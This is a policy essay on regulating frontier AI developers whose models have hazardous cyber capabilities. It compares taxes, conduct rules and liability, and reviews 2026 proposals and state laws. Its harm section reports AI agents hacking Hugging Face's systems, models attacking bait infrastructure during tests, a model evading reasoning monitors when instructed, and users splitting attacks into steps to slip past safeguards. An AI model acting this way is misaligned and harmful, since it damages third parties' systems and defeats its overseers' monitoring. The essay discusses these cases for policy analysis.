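# Regulating frontier AI developers that can lawfully sell hazardous capabilities

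## What frontier developers may lawfully sell, and three ways to regulate the seller

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. They sell access by subscription or by the token (a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word), and customers use the models for tasks such as programming, research and office work. Some of the models' capabilities are hazardous, meaning they have lawful uses but can also help someone cause serious harm. The clearest example is software security, where an engineer who wants to repair a flaw and a thief who wants to break in through it both have to find it first. Governments that want to reduce the harm without banning the product can tax the seller, order it to behave in certain ways, or let the people it injures sue.

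### Two products

GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September 2026. It is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for handling dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

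OpenAI ran its main tests without the safeguards that apply to customers. According to its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Astra scored 39% on that test, compared with 5.5% for Sol, and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Expert-led assessments also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

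The outside evidence is somewhat weaker. Irregular, a security firm that tested the model, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release. The classification is therefore best read as the seller's judgment of its own product. The seller also has mixed motives, since the label caused delay but advertises the model's strength.

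Ordinary customers get only part of this. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying ChatGPT users and to developers, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That version will review code for security problems and write patches, but it refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI plans to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue access program. Accounts OpenAI judges to be higher risk get a model that refuses more.

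Anthropic had made a similar distinction three months earlier, with one model under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine what a model does. Fable 5 is available to anyone and comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects and redirect them to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic sells it only to vetted partners, at first those who defend critical software. In April, the company had judged a preview of this class of model too dangerous for general release. A public version followed in less than three months, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic kept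 the two tiers when it released version 5.1 in September.

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that outside bug hunters spent more than 1,000 hours testing the barrier between the tiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across the board. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first test. Anthropic does not expect to prevent such jailbreaks altogether, but aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

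Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, the same as OpenAI's Astra. Equal prices aren't necessarily a mistake, since vetting may well make the average Mythos customer safer than the average Fable customer. But they do show that the difference between the two products is who may buy them, and that neither price reflects the harm that misuse could cause to others.

### The legal default

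OpenAI and Anthropic set these limits largely through their own policies. In the United States and the European Union, a company may sell an AI model, like most goods and services, unless a law forbids it. Medicines are an exception, because a manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before the first sale. No American federal statute requires such approval for AI models. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain practices and imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and a few American states have enacted duties of their own. None of these laws requires a developer to get a permit before selling a general-purpose model.

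Older criminal law punishes people who break into computers and people who knowingly help them. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems also covers some sellers. It requires member states to make it a crime to sell a program designed or adapted primarily for such attacks if the seller intends that use. A general-purpose model is not covered, because its developer built it for many other uses, usually does not know about the particular attack, and has installed filters to prevent it. Prosecutors can charge the attacker if they find him, but they will seldom have a case against the developer.

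Export law controls what a company may supply to foreign buyers, and it can take effect quickly. Enterprise AI World reported that a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, days after their launch. Anthropic later restored both. Export law serves national security and foreign policy, and it gives domestic companies no general protection against attacks by a developer's domestic customers.

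Developers are also subject to consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and EU law has a close counterpart. A developer that advertised safeguards it did not have could be liable under either. But these laws mainly protect a company's customers and prospective customers, and a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the developer.

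### External harm

The hospital's loss is an external harm, meaning that it falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer, so the price leaves it out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer sells a year's access to a model for $1,000. Serving the customer costs the developer $600, so it gains $400. The access is worth $1,500 to the customer, who gains $500. Together they gain $900. If one such sale in 1,000 leads to an attack that costs strangers $2 million, the expected loss to strangers from each sale is $2,000.

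The sale is lawful and benefits both seller and buyer, but on average it leaves society as a whole $1,100 worse off. This can happen even if neither party is wicked or careless, because neither has a reason to count the $2,000 in expected harm to others.

Suppose next that a safeguard would cost the developer $100 per sale and cut the chance of an attack to one in 10,000. The expected harm drops to $200, and the sale now has a net benefit of $600. But the developer's profit falls from $400 to $300, and the people who benefit from the safeguard are not its customers. Real safeguards have similar drawbacks for developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring Astra, and OpenAI warns customers that the extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Developers still pay for safeguards out of conviction, concern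 for their reputation or fear of what governments might do. But the example gives a reason to expect fewer safeguards than the harm would justify, particularly when a rival is willing to do without them.

### Tax, rule and liability

The three instruments differ in when the state acts and in what it has to know.

| Instrument | When the state acts | What the charge or order attaches to | What the state must know |
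|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective tax | Before any harm | Each unit sold | How much external harm one more unit causes |
| Command-and-control rule | Before any harm | The developer's conduct | Which conduct reduces harm, and whether the developer complied |
| Liability | After harm | Each injury | What caused the injury, who is responsible, and how large the loss was |

A corrective tax equals the external harm that one more unit causes, which is $2,000 a sale in the example. The developer would then need at least $2,600 to break even, but the customer would pay at most $1,500, so the sale would not happen. A customer who values access at $5,000 would still buy, which is the right result because $5,000 is more than the cost of service and the expected harm combined. Officials don't have to decide who deserves access or how to build a safer model, but they do have to estimate the harm and lower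 the tax for a developer that installs the safeguard. If the tax stayed at $2,000, the developer would still gain nothing by spending $100 on the safeguard.

A command-and-control rule is a legal order to do or not do something, with a penalty for disobeying. Here it would require the safeguard. Officials don't need a precise estimate of the $2 million, because $100 is a good bargain across a wide range of estimates. But they do need to know whether the safeguard works, and that knowledge quickly becomes outdated. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber protections with each launch since February 2026, so a rule that copied the February version would have been out of date well before Astra. An approval rule is a stricter kind of command-and-control rule that keeps a product off the market unless an authority permits it, or lets the authority withdraw it.

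Under liability, the state acts only after an attack, when the victim sues and a court orders the developer to pay $2 million. A developer that expects one attack for every 1,000 subscriptions it sells faces the same $2,000 a sale as under the tax. Spending $100 on the safeguard removes $1,800 of expected damages, so the developer has a strong reason to do it. The government doesn't have to estimate the odds in advance. This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the seller pays whether or not it took reasonable care. Under negligence, it pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, so a developer that had installed the safeguard might owe nothing for the attacks that still got through. Both versions work only if the victim can show where the attack came from and the developer has the money to pay.

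### Where the harm comes from

The example of a customer who attacks somebody is a case of misuse, the first of two routes to severe cyber harm that OpenAI considers in its safety document for Astra. The document's worst cases are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the financial system with losses in the billions. OpenAI expects some users to disguise an attack by splitting it into steps that are each permissible, spread over several sessions or accounts, and others to take over a trusted customer's account. In tests of cyber requests written to get around its safeguards, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model by itself therefore failed to refuse about one in twelve of these requests, though the product on sale has further filters.

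In the second route, which needs no malicious customer, a model with these abilities can act outside its developer's or user's instructions, for instance by breaking into a system that blocks it from completing its task. This happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left nearby infrastructure open to attack as bait. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked this infrastructure in 56% of trials according to the company's September 1 account, or 48% according to its launch page two days later. Astra never did. The following week, OpenAI added a caution to the safety document that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also found in its tests that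 Astra can sometimes evade the monitors that read its written reasoning when testers instruct it to try.

A model can take unauthorized action before any sale, which matters for the choice of instrument. OpenAI has the same concern about models still in development. A tax on tokens sold would collect nothing if a model caused damage during training, but a rule on how companies test their models, or a lawsuit by the injured company, could still apply.

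Many small harms can also add up to a large one. The companies' safety documents are less help here because they concentrate on catastrophes. If AI models made fraudulent messages slightly more convincing, and ten million people each lost an extra $50, the total would be $500 million. No victim would have a loss worth suing over, several developers' models would have contributed, and no single message would trigger a filter. This is diffuse harm, which is spread over many victims or comes from many sources, so that no one loss or seller stands out. Anthropic has identified a similar problem among the sellers. Its system card for Fable 5 describes a classifier for requests about building frontier models, and gives as the reason that helping other developers could speed up the whole field, including developers with weaker safeguards. The company says it is unsure how severe that risk is, and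 any one request adds very little to it.

### Why a ban is a separate question

Some people think the product should not exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, argues for an international agreement to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The campaign group PauseAI wants to stop training of the most powerful general systems until their makers can show that the systems are safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed the statement.

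These proposals concern development more than sale. A law that only stopped OpenAI from selling Astra would leave the model running inside OpenAI, where it could still take unauthorized actions. It would also take Astra away from the defenders who use it to find and patch flaws. The argument for a ban depends mostly on whether future systems could do damage so great and permanent that no benefit to buyers would outweigh it and no safeguard could be trusted to prevent it. If they could, a tax or a damages award would be of little use, since there may be no one left alive to collect it. Those who reject that argument, or accept it only for systems well beyond those now on the market, still have to decide what to do about a product like Astra, which is already on sale and useful to most of its buyers.

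## Taxes on AI sales, tokens and data centers

A corrective tax leaves the product on sale and changes its price. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for such taxes in 1920. The formula is:

*t* = Δ*E*(*H*) / Δ*q*

Here *t* is the tax per unit, *H* is the harm to outsiders, *E*(*H*) is its expected value (the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability), and *q* is the quantity sold. One more unit can add more or less harm than the average unit. If a developer has sold to a thousand vetted hospitals and the next buyer is anonymous, the next sale probably adds more harm than the average earlier sale.

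The argument for taxing AI this way assumes that officials can estimate the harm, that the tax base (what is taxed) rises and falls with the harm, and that sellers can lower their tax by making the product safer. These assumptions hold fairly well for some harms from AI, such as strain on a local power grid, but much less well for cyberattacks.

### Testing the premises

Utilities already meter electricity and water, so officials know how much a data center uses, even if they can't easily tell how much of it goes to AI. There is no equivalent measurement for cyber harm. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, Faivre and Cen (2026) count cyberattacks among the costs that AI companies push onto others. But they concede that the expected harm is uncertain before misuse occurs, because it is hard to forecast who will exploit which capabilities. They describe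 estimates of catastrophic harm as inherently speculative.

An error in the estimate passes straight into the tax. The earlier example put the tax at $2,000 a sale because one sale in 1,000 led to an attack. If the true odds are one in 10,000, the right tax is $200, and if they are one in 100 it is $20,000. A model that has been on sale for a few months has no long record of losses to narrow that range. (When officials are this unsure, a limit may work better than a price.)

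Taxes on AI sales, tokens or data centers don't closely track the harm done with AI. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, an attacker who used 100 million output tokens would spend $5,000. A 3% sales tax would add $150, and a bank that used the same number of tokens to summarize its correspondence would owe the same amount. If the attack cost its victims $2 million, the tax on the attacker's tokens would cover less than 0.01% of the loss.

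Another problem with taxing revenue is that the tax depends on a model's price, not its danger. If a developer halves its price, its tax per token also halves, though each token is as dangerous as before. Since Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 cost the same, a percentage tax would tax them equally.

Some harm, like the break-in at Hugging Face, involves no taxable sale. An attacker can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and run it on his own computers without buying any tokens.

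A tax can lead sellers to make a product safer only if the tax they owe depends on how safe the product is, which it doesn't under a flat rate.

### Two developers and one tax rate

Suppose two developers each sell a billion tokens a month. One causes expected external harm of $2.00 per million tokens and the other $0.20 (both figures are invented). The government taxes both at the average, $1.10 per million tokens.

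The tax raises $2,200 a month, which equals the total expected harm, but the rate is wrong for both developers. The safer developer pays $0.90 too much per million tokens and loses customers whose use was worth more than its production cost and expected harm combined. The riskier developer pays $0.90 too little and keeps customers whose use is worth less than that total.

Suppose the riskier developer could cut its harm from $2.00 to $0.50 by spending $0.30 per million tokens on better filters. Society would gain much more than the filters cost, but the developer's tax would stay at $1.10, so it would lose $0.30 by adding them. The safer developer has no reason to improve either. Recalculating the average each year would help a little, but the developer would share the saving with its competitors. In a market of ten equal developers, its own tax would fall by $0.15, half of what the filters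 cost.

Under a tax scaled to each developer's own harm, installing the filters would cut the riskier developer's tax from $2.00 to $0.50, leaving it $1.20 better off after paying for them. Until it installed them, its tax would be $1.80 higher than its rival's, giving customers who don't need the riskier product a reason to switch.

### What a safety rating would have to measure

To set such a tax, officials would need a safety rating they could convert into dollars. They would have to know how often customers try to do harm, how often the safeguards fail, how much a successful attempt costs the victims, and how much of that loss would have happened anyway if the customer had used a rival's model or no model at all.

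A tax based only on how often a model refuses hazardous requests can be badly wrong. In OpenAI's refusal tests, Astra let through 8.5% of the disguised cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol let through 41%, so such a tax would be about four-fifths lower for Astra than for Sol. But Astra also scored about seven times as high as Sol on OpenAI's test of exploiting recent flaws in a browser engine. Nobody knows whether the damage per successful request rises in the same proportion, but if it does, the tax should be higher for Astra.

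An imperfect rating can still improve on a uniform tax. If officials can only sort developers into a $2.00 band and a $0.20 band, a developer placed in the wrong band faces a tax that is off by $1.80, twice the $0.90 error under the uniform rate. The economic loss from a wrong tax grows roughly with the square of the error, so each misplacement causes about four times the loss that the uniform rate would. On that measure, the two-band tax is better if officials misplace fewer than a quarter of developers. The calculation leaves out the incentive to install better safeguards, which strengthens the case for bands, though bands also give developers a reason to cheat on the test.

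Some taxes are already scaled to performance. Britain taxes soft drinks at higher rates if they contain more sugar, and many manufacturers changed their recipes to pay less or nothing. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed ending a valuable tax deduction for all data centers except those with a sufficiently high LEED certification, a green-building rating, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, has suggested an excise tax on data centers' energy use that the government could adjust for operators that lower residential power rates by at least 1%.

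A tax based on a model's safeguards would be harder to set than one based on sugar content, which a laboratory can measure, or on a building's design, which stays more or less the same. Safeguards can fail the day after a test if someone publishes a new way around them, and the developer may replace the model within months. An insurer setting a premium for the developer would face much the same problem.

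### The proposals of 2026

Three proposals for federal taxes on AI drew attention in the second half of 2026. Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats introduced a token tax on August 6 in the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed a tax on data centers in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) and later released draft legislation. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a much higher rate in a policy paper.

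| Proposal | Tax base | Rate | Use of the money | Stage in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's token tax | Value of tokens or revenue from AI, whichever yields more tax | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue at first, rising with unemployment | Creating jobs to offset layoffs | Introduced and referred to two House committees |
| Wyden's excise | Gross receipts of data centers | Undecided, but higher for data centers that the largest cloud companies use | Aid to workers and communities, with details open | Discussion draft |
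| Gallego's excise | Gross revenue of data centers | 10% | Public works jobs | Policy paper |

The starting rates for Casar's tax apply while unemployment is 5% or less (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The tax is aimed at job displacement, as its treatment of open-weight models shows. A company that deploys such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*), so a criminal gang using the same model to break into hospitals would owe nothing under that provision.

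Wyden's tax would apply to some activity that a token tax misses. If a company runs models in its own data center, it may have no receipts from that data center to tax. The white paper therefore proposes a minimum taxable amount for the largest operators and customers, calculated from yearly expenses such as wages and electricity, part of the cost of buildings and equipment, and a markup for profit. The company would pay tax on that amount or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher. This could cover the computing used for training and internal tests, including a test that goes wrong. But the tax owed would depend on the data center's costs, regardless of what the models did.

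Gallego would spend the revenue on a federal public works program meant to prevent mass unemployment from AI, and would also consider a token tax, according to *Сенатор от Аризоны пообещал налог на роботов, дата-центры и ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

Neither the three taxes nor the other prominent plans are meant to reduce hazardous capability. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax on data centers' energy use to pay for health care, jobs and education, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Virginia has gone further than Congress by approving the country's first statewide tax tied to data centers' electricity consumption, according to Taylor's *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (2026). In November, President Trump promised "a tremendous tax" on American companies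 that build AI data centers in other countries, without giving details. He aimed to keep construction at home, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on everything from chips and electricity to robotaxis and layoffs, but none on dangerous capability. The goals Ramzanali gives include raising revenue, making data centers pay for the costs they impose on communities, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking the power of large companies. He publicly supported Casar's bill, so he had no obvious reason to understate what AI taxes could do. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complained that lawmakers had started arguing about which tax to adopt before deciding what they wanted it to do.

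Senator Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* comes closest to having a safety purpose. It would make large AI companies hand over newly issued shares until the government held half of each company. A commission would vote those shares and have to promote several goals, including public safety. Its representatives on a company's board could pursue those goals even against the company's financial interests. Government ownership might well change how a developer behaves, but the bill would not charge developers more for weaker safeguards, since each would give up the same half regardless of how good its safeguards were.

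Taxes with other purposes could still reduce misuse if they made AI expensive enough that people used less of it. A tax of 2% or 3% would probably have only a small effect. But a tax that raised the price of computing would also make it more expensive to monitor models for misuse.

### Tax agencies as regulators

Faivre and Cen think governments should use taxes on AI more widely, alongside other regulation. Taxes can discourage harmful activity, compensate the people it harms, and fund oversight. They argue that a tax could take effect sooner than a new safety regulator, because companies already know how to file and pay, and tax agencies already know how to assess, collect, audit and enforce. A new regulator would have to hire scarce experts and develop testing methods that are still immature. In the United States, a tax would also be easier to pass, because Congress can use budget reconciliation,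 which avoids the filibuster and so needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

The claim about machinery is persuasive for a tax on tokens, receipts or kilowatt-hours, because an auditor can compare a developer's return with its invoices. It doesn't extend to a tax that varies with safety, because invoices don't show whether a filter stops nine attacks in ten or five. Faivre and Cen count it as an advantage that a tax can work without technical requirements for AI systems or agreement on contested definitions. That is true of a flat tax, which doesn't reward safeguards. A tax that rewards them would need the expert testers whose scarcity made a tax attractive.

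Their argument about paying for oversight avoids this problem, because a tax can raise money whether or not what it taxes corresponds to the harm. They report that Congress provided up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models. A 3% tax on $1 billion of AI revenue would raise $30 million. As a precedent, they cite the fees on tobacco manufacturers that help fund regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. But the money reaches an AI regulator only if the law reserves it for that purpose, and the sponsors of the 2026 proposals mostly want to spend it on workers and communities.

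Companies may also move abroad to avoid the taxes. The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors lower taxes, warned that Wyden's and Warner's plans leave out foreign data centers and might push investment overseas, Thomson Reuters reported. Wyden's staff acknowledged that the treatment of foreign data centers needed more thought. For cyber harm, relocation would be a bigger problem than the lost revenue, because an attacker can use a model running anywhere to attack an American hospital.

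### Effective rates above 100%

The most specific objection to Wyden's plan comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization. In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, Michel (2026) objects that a tax on revenue applies whether or not the company makes a profit. The extra share of profit it takes equals the tax rate divided by the profit margin, so a 3% tax takes 20% of profit from a company with a 15% margin and 30% from one with a 10% margin.

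Michel applied a 3% tax on revenue to the Tax Foundation's model of a $1 billion data center with $220 million in revenue and a 15% profit margin. The tax would cost the data center $6.6 million, or 20% of its profit. That would raise its total taxes from an estimated 80% of profit to 100% in Santa Clara County, California, and from 24% to 44% in Charlotte, North Carolina. With a 10% margin, total taxes would exceed profit in four of the model's 12 locations. Gallego's 10% rate, which Michel did not examine, would take two-thirds of profit at the 15% margin, before any other tax.

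These figures assume that the data center can't raise its prices. With demand for computing as strong as it was in 2026, operators could probably pass on part of the tax to AI developers, who could pass it on to their customers. Michel's 3% is his reading of the white paper's "low single-digit rate", and the later draft doesn't set a rate.

The objection is serious for a tax meant to raise revenue, because the tax would fall most heavily on the least profitable operators, while Wyden means it to fall on the biggest. The objection is weaker against a corrective tax. A chemical plant that poisons a river does the same damage in a year when it loses money, and a plant that can't pay for the damage arguably should close. Taxing profit instead would work poorly, since OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ramzanali, aren't profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. But Wyden can't defend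 his tax as a corrective for cyberattacks, because it would be the same whether the data center ran a well-guarded model or a poorly guarded one.

### Alcohol and tobacco

Governments have taxed alcohol and tobacco for centuries, and there is strong evidence that higher prices reduce consumption. *Effects of beverage alcohol price and tax levels on drinking* (Wagenaar, Salois and Komro, 2009) combined 1,003 estimates from 112 studies. On average, when prices rose 10%, consumption fell 4.6% for beer, 6.9% for wine and 8.0% for spirits. The International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in a 2011 handbook that a 10% price rise reduces tobacco consumption by about 4% in high-income countries.

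Higher alcohol taxes also reduce harm. A second review by Wagenaar, Tobler and Komro, *Effects of Alcohol Tax and Price Policies on Morbidity and Mortality* (2010), estimated that doubling alcohol taxes would reduce alcohol-related deaths by 35%, traffic crash deaths by 11%, violence by 2% and crime by 1.4%. These percentages closely match the review's correlation coefficients, such as −0.347 for alcohol-related disease and injury. A correlation isn't a percentage change, so the ranking of the effects is more reliable than their sizes.

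That order weakens the case for a tax on AI. Alcohol prices have their largest effect on disease and injury, much of which comes from how much people drink. They have much less effect on violence and crime, which a minority of drinkers commit against other people, and a cyberattack is that kind of harm. Heavy drinkers also respond less to price than other drinkers do. The 2009 review found that a 10% price rise reduced heavy drinking by only 2.8%.

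In the example of the $1,000 subscription, suppose a tax adds $100 to the price and the 1,000 subscribers, one of whom is the attacker, respond to the increase as beer drinkers do. About 46 of them would leave. The attacker is unlikely to be among them if he expects to make far more than $100 from the attack. Even if he were as sensitive to price as everyone else, the tax would reduce the expected harm by only 4.6%, while the safeguard, which also costs $100 a sale, reduces it by 90%.

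Attackers can also avoid the price by taking over a paying customer's account or switching to an open-weight model. Smokers can avoid cigarette taxes by buying smuggled cigarettes, but most don't, and public health gains a great deal from those who smoke less instead. A cigarette tax can therefore work even if some smokers evade it, but protection against severe cyberattacks depends on stopping a few determined people.

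The comparison works better where harm comes from total volume. If millions of slightly more persuasive messages each cause a small loss, a volume tax might do some good by reducing the use of AI for such messages.

### Credits for safety spending

The government could use tax credits to pay developers for preventing harm instead of charging them for causing it. A tax credit lets a company subtract part of what it spends on a given activity from the tax it owes. Faivre and Cen mention credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks, but warn that such credits are harder to define and enforce and that companies could game them.

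With a 30% credit, the $100 safeguard in the subscription example would cost the developer $70. A developer that cares only about profit still won't buy it. One that thinks the safeguard is worth $80 a sale to its reputation will buy it, but wouldn't have at full price. A credit for spending therefore gets developers to act if they were nearly willing to, and it also pays those that would have acted anyway. It doesn't add the remaining $200 of expected harm per sale to the price.

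The government would also have to decide what counts as safety spending. Making a model follow instructions more reliably can reduce accidents, but it also improves the product. The federal research credit has already raised a similar question. In October 2026 a bipartisan group of House members asked the Treasury to look into reports that companies were claiming the credit for data center development costs, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

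An ordinary credit against income tax would be worth little for now to OpenAI or Anthropic, since neither owes that tax. The government could pay the credit in cash, or set it against a tax on tokens, which a developer would owe whether or not it makes a profit. In the two-developer example, a tax of $2.00 per million tokens with a credit of $1.80 for the safer developer gives the same result as taxing each on its own harm. Both approaches require the same safety rating.

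## Rules on how developers must behave

A tax that rewards safeguards needs a safety rating that officials can convert into dollars. A rule doesn't, but officials have to decide whether it should prescribe the safeguard itself, the result the safeguard must achieve, the steps a developer must take in choosing it, or what the developer must tell the public and the state. American states have so far mostly prescribed steps and disclosures.

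### Four kinds of rule

A technique rule prescribes a particular safeguard. For example, a legislature could require developers to run every request for exploit code through a separate classifier. An inspector would only have to confirm from the developer's settings and logs that the classifier was switched on. The inspector would learn little about whether it stopped anyone. A developer with a better method would still have to pay for the prescribed one.

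A result rule leaves the method to the developer. New York's legislature passed one in its first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. To find a breach, an inspector would have to estimate the risk. Waiting to see whether the model causes harm wouldn't help much, because a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 95% chance of getting through its first year without one.

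A test score is easier to observe. If the law allowed a model to comply with at most 5% of disguised cyber requests, Astra would fail, since it complied with 8.5% in OpenAI's tests. But developers would have a reason to train for the test, and the score wouldn't measure how much damage each successful request could do.

A process rule prescribes steps that a developer must take. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. An inspector would check the records to see who ran the tests, when, and what happened to the findings. A developer might take every required step and still have a dangerous product.

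Some breaches of disclosure rules are harder to detect than others. California requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and anyone can check online whether one is missing. To show that a report is false, an inspector has to compare it with the developer's internal records. An unreported incident is harder still to find, because the inspector has to hear of it from someone else, such as a victim or an employee. This is why California and Illinois protect employees who come forward.

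### The duties in four laws

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York then replaced much of its RAISE Act with California's text and dropped the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

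The table compares the duties in *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), the amended New York act (bill S8828; New York State Senate, 2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025 |
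| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York; academic research is exempt | Same thresholds as California | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What large developers must write | A safety framework covering ten topics | A framework on the same topics, "in detail" | A framework on the same topics | Records of model evaluations and adversarial tests |
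| What they must publish | The framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | No safety framework |
| What they must report to the state | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries; a statement of the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries and statement | Serious incidents "without undue delay" |
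| Risk the law addresses | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same | Same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
| Required level of safety | None | None | None | Developers must mitigate systemic risks and provide "adequate" cybersecurity, with no figure for either |

The state frameworks cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models that it uses only internally. The last topic covers harm that a model could cause before it is sold. California lets a developer replace the default schedule for its reports on internal use with another reasonable one, while New York and Illinois require the state to agree to the change.

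A developer may publish its transparency report on the day of release, so officials might not learn about a model before its customers do. It may also redact trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

The European duties leave more to interpretation. A developer must evaluate its model with tools that reflect the state of the art, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, and may rely on a code of practice to show that it complies, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The code is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer that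 follows neither the code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

### Harms that the definitions leave out

Under the state laws, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves a loss above the threshold and the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

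The condition about human oversight matters a great deal for a product like Astra. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write its exploits but chooses the targets and directs each step itself. Even if the attack causes billions of dollars in damage, it may fall outside the definition, because the weapons clause doesn't mention cyberattacks and the cyberattack clause applies only when the model acts largely by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic guard against this kind of misuse under their own policies, but it is unclear how far the state laws would require them to.

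Smaller harms also fall outside the definition. The $2 million attack on a hospital is far below the threshold, and the fraud that cost ten million people $50 each was not a single incident. Europe's definition can cover all of these if the harm can spread at scale, because it includes any reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public security or society as a whole. But it is somewhat circular, because it defines systemic risk as risk specific to highly capable models, and developers can't easily tell from that what they have to prevent.

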